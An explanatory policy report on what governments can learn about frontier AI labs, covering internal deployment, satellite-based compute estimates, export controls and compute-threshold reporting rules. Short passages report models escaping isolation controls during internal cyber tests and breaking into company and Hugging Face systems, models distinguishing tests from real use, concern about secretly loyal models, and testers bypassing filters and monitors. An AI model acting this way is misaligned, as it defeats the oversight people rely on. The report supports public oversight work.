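# What governments currently know about activity inside frontier AI labs

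## What happens inside a frontier lab and what a government would need to know

A frontier developer is one of the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead, and several Chinese companies are some months behind. Anyone can try the products these companies sell, but it is much harder to see what happens before release. A developer may train a model, test it and use it in its own research for weeks or months while nobody outside the company knows what the model can do.

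### One model, from chips to customers

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training a frontier model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some developers own their chips and others rent them. Either way, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

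The training run turns this computing power into a model, which is a very long list of numbers called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, software feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little ability to follow instructions. The second stage, post-training, relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is the stage where a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant.

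Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A recent AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a hundred thousand chips together do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days.

Legislators like training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, and several laws attach duties to a threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. But it has been getting worse as a guide to what a model can do. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced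 the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

Developers test intermediate versions of a model during training, then train further and test again until the results satisfy them. Some of these versions are "helpful-only", meaning that they comply with any request because they lack the usual safety training and filters. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols. Using such a version is a sensible way to measure raw capability, but it also means that the most dangerous version of a model may be one that customers never use. Under the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), a developer should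 have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

Internal deployment is when a company's staff use its model for their own work, before or without releasing it to outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development by whether the system is already performing tasks and producing value for the company. Engineers use the model to write code and researchers use it to design and analyse experiments, and some of that work goes into the model's successor. Internal versions often have fewer restrictions than the versions customers use. They may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code or launch training runs. Some employees can also rewrite the standing instructions that govern the system's behaviour.

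The definition of internal use is imprecise because a company can keep using a model internally after it starts selling it, with the filters off or with wider permissions. Delaney and colleagues count that as internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether the model does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, regardless of whether it has been released. If a reporting rule covered only unreleased models, the company could stop reporting on a model the day it launched, even though the riskiest use of it continued.

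Labs keep models internal for widely varying lengths of time. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. For GPT-5, the only published figure is the three weeks that METR, an independent testing organisation, had with the model before release; OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7.

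The gap between internal and public models could widen again. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its maker if competitors cannot buy it. Of 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public release. One of them described a middle course in which the company keeps a large model for internal use and sells cheaper models trained on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. The public models would then be weaker than the one staff use, so testing them would reveal only part of what the company's AI can do.

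Internal deployment is also where some problems first appear. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reported that staff later regained limited access.

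Next, a developer may give the model to selected partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally. Public release, if it happens, comes last. Most developers then keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. Some publish the weights for anyone to download, which they cannot undo.

Real projects move through these stages less neatly than the list suggests. Internal systems have no launch date by which they must be final, so staff can keep retraining them and connecting them to other systems. Kwon and Casper point out that a one-time check will miss many of these changes.

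### Why governments care about the earlier stages

Safety testing just before release does not suit frontier AI, because a spy can steal a model, an employee can misuse it, and the model itself can do damage before any customer uses it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) was an early statement of this argument. Testing just before release is a habit from consumer products, and it suits cars and toys because the main danger is to the buyer.

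Cyberattack is the concern with the firmest evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) classed the company's model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own rules. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reached this conclusion while still preparing the safeguards for release, so the ability existed inside the company before release.

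The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remains uncertain how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work still holds people back.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Nothing on that scale has happened. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models had circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and broken into parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

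The last concern is that a company, or a few insiders, could use a powerful model to gain unaccountable power. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), executives may face unprecedented temptation to give a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve everyone. The paper bases this on an analogy with corporate frauds such as Enron and Theranos, and cites no AI case. The concern still affects what a government should ask for, because executives are a poor source of information about their own conduct.

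### What an official would ask

An official with these worries needs answers to four questions about any given model:

- Does it exist?
- What can it do?
- Who is using it, and for what?
- Are the safeguards real?

Officials may not know that a model exists, because a company need not announce a training run. A single run can also produce dozens of variants, so officials have to learn which of them matter and how they are related. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one. A legal power to demand information does not solve the problem by itself. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let officials request code, data and weights, but Kwon and Casper argue that officials would first have to know which company to ask, and a purely internal system gives them no reason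 to ask.

A model's capability changes with every round of training and every new tool, so any assessment of it needs a date. The assessment also needs to specify the version, because the helpful-only model and the public one can behave very differently. Developers have internal measures that outsiders rarely see. One is pretraining loss, which shows how well the raw model compresses text and helps researchers forecast its eventual strength. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds later. Tests of the finished model have a different weakness, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

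Public information is least helpful on the question of how a lab uses its models. A lab may use the same model to draft emails and to rewrite the training code for its successor, but the consequences of a failure would be very different in the two cases. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs disclose, among other details, how long the model works without human steering (seconds, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. Anthropic has begun to publish something similar. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and where the company's computing power goes.

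A company can truthfully write that it monitors its models even if the monitoring has gaps. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, with Anthropic's permission, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A written description of those systems would probably not have revealed them. Officials also need some information that should not be published. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their defences against malicious insiders to regulators in confidence, since a public description would help the insiders.

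### How good is the answer?

An official can get an answer in four ways, some more reliable than others. Suppose a developer says that software monitors everything its internal model does and can stop the model.

In the simplest case, the *company has told the official* in a report or a meeting. This is often the most detailed information available because the developer knows its model best, but the developer also chose what to include.

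The claim is more credible when the government has tested it by having its own staff try to get a model past the monitor. Government testers have done comparable work on safeguards for public products. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American testers non-public versions of their filters, that the testers found ways around them, and that the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Such a test covers only what the developer hands over, so it cannot show that the developer applies the same monitor to its own staff's work every day.

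An official, a journalist or a researcher can *observe* other facts *from outside*, such as the construction of a data centre or the behaviour of a model after release. These observations do not depend on the company's candour, but they are usually imprecise. Outsiders can observe almost nothing that would help them check the monitoring claim. Released products generate user complaints, independent research and press coverage, but Kwon and Casper stress that internal deployment generates none of these.

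The fourth grade is information *checked by someone with the power to check*. This report uses "verification authority" to mean the legal power to demand records, test, audit or inspect. Someone with this authority could require the monitor's logs, compare them with the model's actual activity and question the engineers who run it. As examples from other industries, Kwon and Casper cite American nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies, which must file trial protocols and results with the regulator before and during testing.

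A check backed by legal power is clearly the best of the four for questions about use and safeguards. It is less clearly the best for questions about capability, where an official may learn more from a good test by skilled people than from an audit of the company's files.

### Who receives the information

No single government body collects all of this. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that assessments under a new presidential order may build on CAISI's work. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic-intelligence agency, decide which models count as "covered frontier models" for voluntary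 early review, in consultation with White House officials such as the National Cyber Director. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives developers' reports under a state law, SB 53. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, registers generative AI services before companies offer them to the public.

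## Estimating training from chips, data centres and electricity

A frontier developer can hide a model much more easily than the building where the model trains. A large AI data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, has to get rid of the same amount of heat, and usually needs permits from a local government. An analyst can therefore estimate the company's computing power without its help, and from that the largest model it could be training. Estimates of a single site's electrical capacity are usually quite good, but estimates of what the chips are doing are much worse.

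### Finding and measuring a site

The most detailed public work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI data centres. On December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). SemiAnalysis, a commercial firm, also tracks data centres by satellite but sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

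Epoch gets leads on data centres from news reports, company announcements, social media and its own earlier searches. For example, its researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a nearby Meta site in a business park in New Albany. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for recently cleared land. From above, an AI data centre looks like a warehouse with an electrical substation, a row of backup generators and cooling units that have large fans.

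The cooling units are the most useful of these, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that they are hard to hide. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre's cooling capacity is close to the electrical capacity of its computers. Epoch's analysts count the units and fans, measure the fans, and estimate the cooling capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

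The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the cooling equipment. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method is also harder to apply to Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

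Permits can help show how much power a data centre is designed to use and who owns it. Backup generators burn diesel, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often size the generators to power the whole site, although this is becoming less common at the largest ones. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. But permits describe plans, which change, and some local governments do not put them online. Drone video and thermal images can show whether a finished building is running.

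Companies sometimes publish a site's power capacity and number of chips. Crusoe, which is involved in OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave both figures for the site in a 2024 report. Epoch found six sources that put each Abilene building at between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Requests to connect to the grid can appear before there is anything to photograph, but many are for data centres that will never be built, so an official who added them up would overestimate future construction. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs and other measures meant to weed out speculative projects.

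Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of computing power capacity, in megawatts, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Product specifications suggest that the cooling model alone could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, although Epoch has not seen errors that large where it could check.

The next step is to work out which chips are inside. When no document gives the type, Epoch looks at what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it assumes Nvidia B200 chips for a Microsoft site that began operating by the second quarter of 2025. Chip sales therefore matter even to an analyst with perfect pictures of the site. Epoch also publishes an estimate of how many AI chips each country has. Its *Geopolitics of AI* describes the estimate as drawing on customs and domestic production data.

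### From megawatts to FLOP

Suppose the evidence shows a site with 100 MW for its computers, filled with Nvidia H100s. The H100 is an older chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Including its share of the server and network equipment, each one needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), so the site holds:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips

At the same rate as in the earlier example (40% of 10^15 operations a second per chip), a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, comes to:

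71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The same building could instead hold a newer chip, Nvidia's B200, which does the work of about 2.5 H100s, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). If the chip itself draws 1.2 kW, the total is about 2.1 kW per chip, using Epoch's multiplier of 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the other computing equipment. The site would then hold only 48,000 chips, but they would produce about 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 100 days. An analyst who knew the electricity use exactly but guessed the wrong chip would be off by two-thirds.

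The format of the numbers affects the estimate even more. The figure of 10^15 operations a second is for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast. Using 8-bit numbers would at most double the estimate, because a real run may achieve a smaller share of the chip's peak speed at 8 bits.

The table changes the first calculation one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

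| Assumption | Training compute (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5 |
| Chips achieve 30% or 50% of their peak | 1.9 or 3.1 |
| Run lasts 50 or 150 days | 1.2 or 3.7 |
| Power estimate is 1.4 times too high or too low | 1.8 or 3.5 |
| The 100 MW includes cooling and other overhead (a factor of 1.4) | 1.8 |
| Half the site does other work | 1.2 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4.9 |
| B200 chips | 4.1 |
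| B200 chips and 8-bit arithmetic | 8.3 |

The errors also multiply. If the 100 MW includes cooling, half the site is busy with other work, and H100s run at 30% of peak for 50 days, the estimate is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If B200s do 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak for 150 days, it is about 1.6 × 10^27, roughly fifty times as much. An official could be fairly confident that such a run would pass a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but could not tell whether it would pass 10^26.

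A training run large enough to trigger a 10^26 FLOP threshold could also take place at a small site missing from Epoch's tracker, the best public one. At the B200 rate in the second calculation, about 24 MW is enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch warns that it can miss sites below 100 MW, and that many of them together could add up to significant computing power.

### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

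Cottier and Bye applied the whole method to Huawei's campus at Horinger without the company's cooperation. The campus is one of China's largest AI data centres and has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers. AI servers pack more than ten times as much power into the same space as the industry average and so need more cooling. The researchers therefore concluded that the north zone probably held no powerful AI chips and excluded it. The cooling model gave 286 MW for the remaining four buildings.

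They then looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts" around them because the blades were turning and the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were running.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the database, scales capacity down because only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly in use. It puts the three working buildings at 170 MW. To work out how many chips the buildings hold, the researchers used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B.

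The estimate for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the ends of the interval correspond to roughly 3% and 12%, so Horinger appears to be far smaller even at the upper end.

Horinger is still large enough to matter, because its chips could do about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP under the same assumptions as before (40% of peak for 100 days). Colossus 2 could reach 10^26 in about two and a half days. The database has seven high-resolution images of Horinger, the latest from August 2026. Images taken months apart can show that a site has grown, but they would not reveal a training run that lasts only a few days.

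### From capacity to use

The same chips can train a model, run small experiments or answer customers' questions. Epoch AI's definition of a data centre covers sites that may do any of these. A building running one huge training job looks the same from above as one running a thousand small ones. This is the main reason a capacity estimate gives an upper limit on training, and it fits with Anthropic's statement in December 2026 that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

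Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). The quality of the evidence varies by company. OpenAI disclosed the total electrical capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted in May 2026 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI was less certain about Anthropic. Securities filings can add spending totals. All of these figures describe a company's computing power as a whole, and an official could not use them to tell that a particular training run had started.

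It is also hard to know who is using a site. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly rent. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Even for a site where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. Rental contracts for particular buildings are often secret, and several tenants may share a building.

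A developer can also spread one run over several sites. Epoch groups buildings that are within about 10 km of each other and have the same chip owner or operator, but says they may or may not be networked together. Outside observers can't see the cables and software that would show whether sites can share a run. Counting each site separately could therefore underestimate the largest possible run, while adding up everything a developer rents could overestimate it.

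### Who holds the records

In the United States, the relevant records are scattered. Local governments have building and air-quality permits, utilities and grid operators have connection requests and power contracts, and customs officials have import records. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, receives applications to send advanced chips abroad. Cloud companies know who rents their chips but do not routinely publish this commercial information.

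Federal energy officials have only recently begun to collect data on individual sites. *US Will Roll Out Pilot Surveys*, a Reuters report, quotes the head of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, as calling data centres a part of the economy that "we don't have a lot of visibility into" in March 2026. That month, EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The questions covered electricity consumption, energy sources and site characteristics. The EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that answers were voluntary, and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that a company had to describe only one of its data centres.

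On November 27 the EIA proposed something much broader, an annual survey of every data centre of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of respondents at about 1,400. One megawatt is enough for about 700 H100s, so the survey would cover data centres much smaller than the 24 MW building in the example above. Comments on the proposal close on January 26, 2027, and the first survey would follow later that year. In 2024 the EIA halted a similar survey of cryptocurrency miners after two of them sued, as Laila Kearney of Reuters reported.

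The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate power grid, has approved a registry to which utilities must report customers using 50 MW or more, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The same report says that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would have the EIA add computing sites to one of its existing forms. The Energy Department has also advised FERC that continuously tracking whether a project enters service, shrinks or is dropped would help assign costs to the right customers, as quoted in Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026).

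These efforts are meant to address concerns about electricity bills and blackouts. Officials could use them to learn that a site exists and how much power it uses, which would replace the weakest part of the satellite method with a measurement. The efforts are not designed to identify the tenant or the model.

No US agency has publicly described combining permits, power data, chip sales and cloud contracts into an estimate for each developer, though an intelligence agency may do so in secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government has a credible private estimate for China, which suggests that ChinaTalk did not know of one. The work is feasible, since Epoch does much of it with public documents and purchased images. A government with the legal power to obtain meter readings and rental contracts could improve considerably on Epoch's results.

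### What export rules reveal

Export controls give the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) direct information about some chips, because an exporter has to apply for a licence and say where the chips are going. This information covers only chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, so it leaves out those that an American developer installs in a data centre in Texas, which need no export licence.

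Until recently there was also a large gap overseas. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power through the cloud was not an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre could therefore give a company remote access to chips even if shipping them to that company's country required a licence. A Chinese developer could train on American chips in a third country, and BIS would receive no licence application for the rental itself.

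A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows the gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence then. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check who their customers are and who owns those customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

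"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 300 B200s. This is small by frontier standards, since 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rule also adds together linked data centres that share work, so an operator cannot avoid it just by splitting a customer's chips among several networked buildings.

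Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. The applications should give BIS its first list of large overseas sites that serve Chinese companies, but they will contain less information about what those companies train. The rule also depends on what the supplier knows, so a customer that successfully hides its ownership may never appear on the list.

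The rule reveals much less about American developers. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter files reports. Those reports should tell BIS about some of the companies' capacity in the five countries. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced and which would have created a worldwide licensing system and a much fuller record of exports. Comments on the new rule are open until January 19, 2027.

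ChinaTalk argues that the United States cannot know how China is using this computing power without a "know your customer" scheme, which would require providers to identify who is renting their chips. The November rule creates a limited version for overseas data centres. A scheme aimed at training would also have to include domestic customers and cover what they were running, because officials already know the identity of companies such as OpenAI.

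The other main proposal is to have chips report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, statements by companies and "pings". In a ping system, the chip answers a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay shows the farthest it could be from that server. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia did not comment, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing.

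How much the law would reveal depends on which option the Commerce Department chose. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would satisfy the version a House committee passed in March 2026. A company that knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive, so random visits would be much better. The department would have up to a year after the law passed to impose any requirement.

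In early December the bill was close to passing, as one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for adding chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and cites a Bloomberg report that the text could appear within days. The House committee's version applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would give officials no new information about a data centre in Texas.

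## Reporting triggered by computing power, and the lapsed US rule

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports on training from companies that were developing very large models or intended to. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no general federal duty to report training has replaced it.

### What companies had to report

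The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have a broad range of uses, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and perform strongly, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. BIS, the export-control bureau, repeated the definition in the Federal Register (2024) when it proposed detailed rules.

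Nobody can confidently apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the order added a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. At the rate used in the earlier examples, a thousand H100 chips would reach the lower threshold in about three days.

Developers had to tell the government about:

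- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or help with something dangerous, and what the company had done to improve safety

Separately, anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they developed AI. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic and drawing roughly 140 MW. Under BIS's proposal, a cluster counted only if its machines were also connected by a network faster than 300 gigabits a second. A developer could still do a 10^26 FLOP run more slowly on a smaller cluster, and the government would then learn of it only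 from the developer's own report.

The list did not include internal use, so a company that finished training a model and then used it for its own research had no specific duty to report that use. BIS could perhaps have asked about it under a catch-all for other information on safety, reliability and national security.

### The quarterly system that never started

BIS began by sending a one-off mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey went out on January 26, 2024, less than three months after the order, and the answers were confidential by law.

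The proposed rule of September 11, 2024 would have made this system permanent. Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS if it was doing a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months of that quarter's due date. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to provide any clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

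The six-month look-ahead was the most valuable part, because officials would usually have heard about a large run before it started. They would have learned later about runs planned at short notice. If a company had decided on April 20 to begin a month-long run on May 1, its next notice would have been due on July 15. Even if BIS had sent questions that day, the answers might not have arrived until August 14, more than ten weeks after the run ended.

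BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the survey. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours, a small burden for companies of this size.

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. BIS never finalised it. The revocation in January ended the instruction to collect reports, which left the government with survey answers about companies' plans from a year earlier. The revocation also ended a separate plan, described in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, for records and reports on foreign customers who use American cloud services, including to train large models.

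### Could a president bring the duty back?

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president prepare American industry to support national defence. Section 705 of the Act gives the president unusually strong powers to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. These powers give the government full authority to verify what companies report, although the proposed rule relied on written answers.

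Revoking the 2023 order did not repeal the Act or cancel an older executive order that had delegated these powers to the Commerce Department, where BIS uses them to survey many industries. A president could therefore restart the survey without a new AI law, provided that Congress has extended section 705. When BIS proposed its rule, that section was due to expire on September 30, 2025.

Some also dispute whether the Act stretches this far. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticised the use of a national-defence law for an order also driven by worries about discrimination and job losses. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* raised questions about the Act's scope and the Constitution. BIS replied in its proposal that arms manufacturers would build these models into their products, so the government had to know who was making the models, whether they were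 reliable and how well their makers protected them from attack.

BIS has a good case for a survey, because section 705 expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Permanent quarterly reports on safety tests are further from that purpose, and the order ended before any court ruled on them.

The present administration's executive order of June 2026 expands voluntary oversight but does not require licensing or preclearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A reporting duty would not necessarily conflict with that approach, since a company could file a report and keep training without anyone's permission.

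### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute on paper before it switches on a single chip. For the first stage of training, a standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make its prediction, and adjusting the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance and can check the calculated total afterwards against its records of chip use.

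California's law, SB 53, also uses the 10^26 threshold. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). A compute threshold is simple and lets developers tell early whether they are covered, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the fifty-fold range in the data-centre example shows.

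The threshold also kept the rules from applying to small companies. BIS noted in 2024 that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's clear, narrow scope but says the definition could be better.

Compute thresholds had critics from the start, including Omaar (2024) in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. But many expected the thresholds to become too low. BIS expected more companies to cross its threshold as the technology advanced. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that SB 53 could gradually cover more developers for the same reason.

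### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026 the opposite problem appeared when Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models fell below 10^26 FLOP, many of them well below. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

Better methods explain much of this. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Post-training can also add a lot of capability. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

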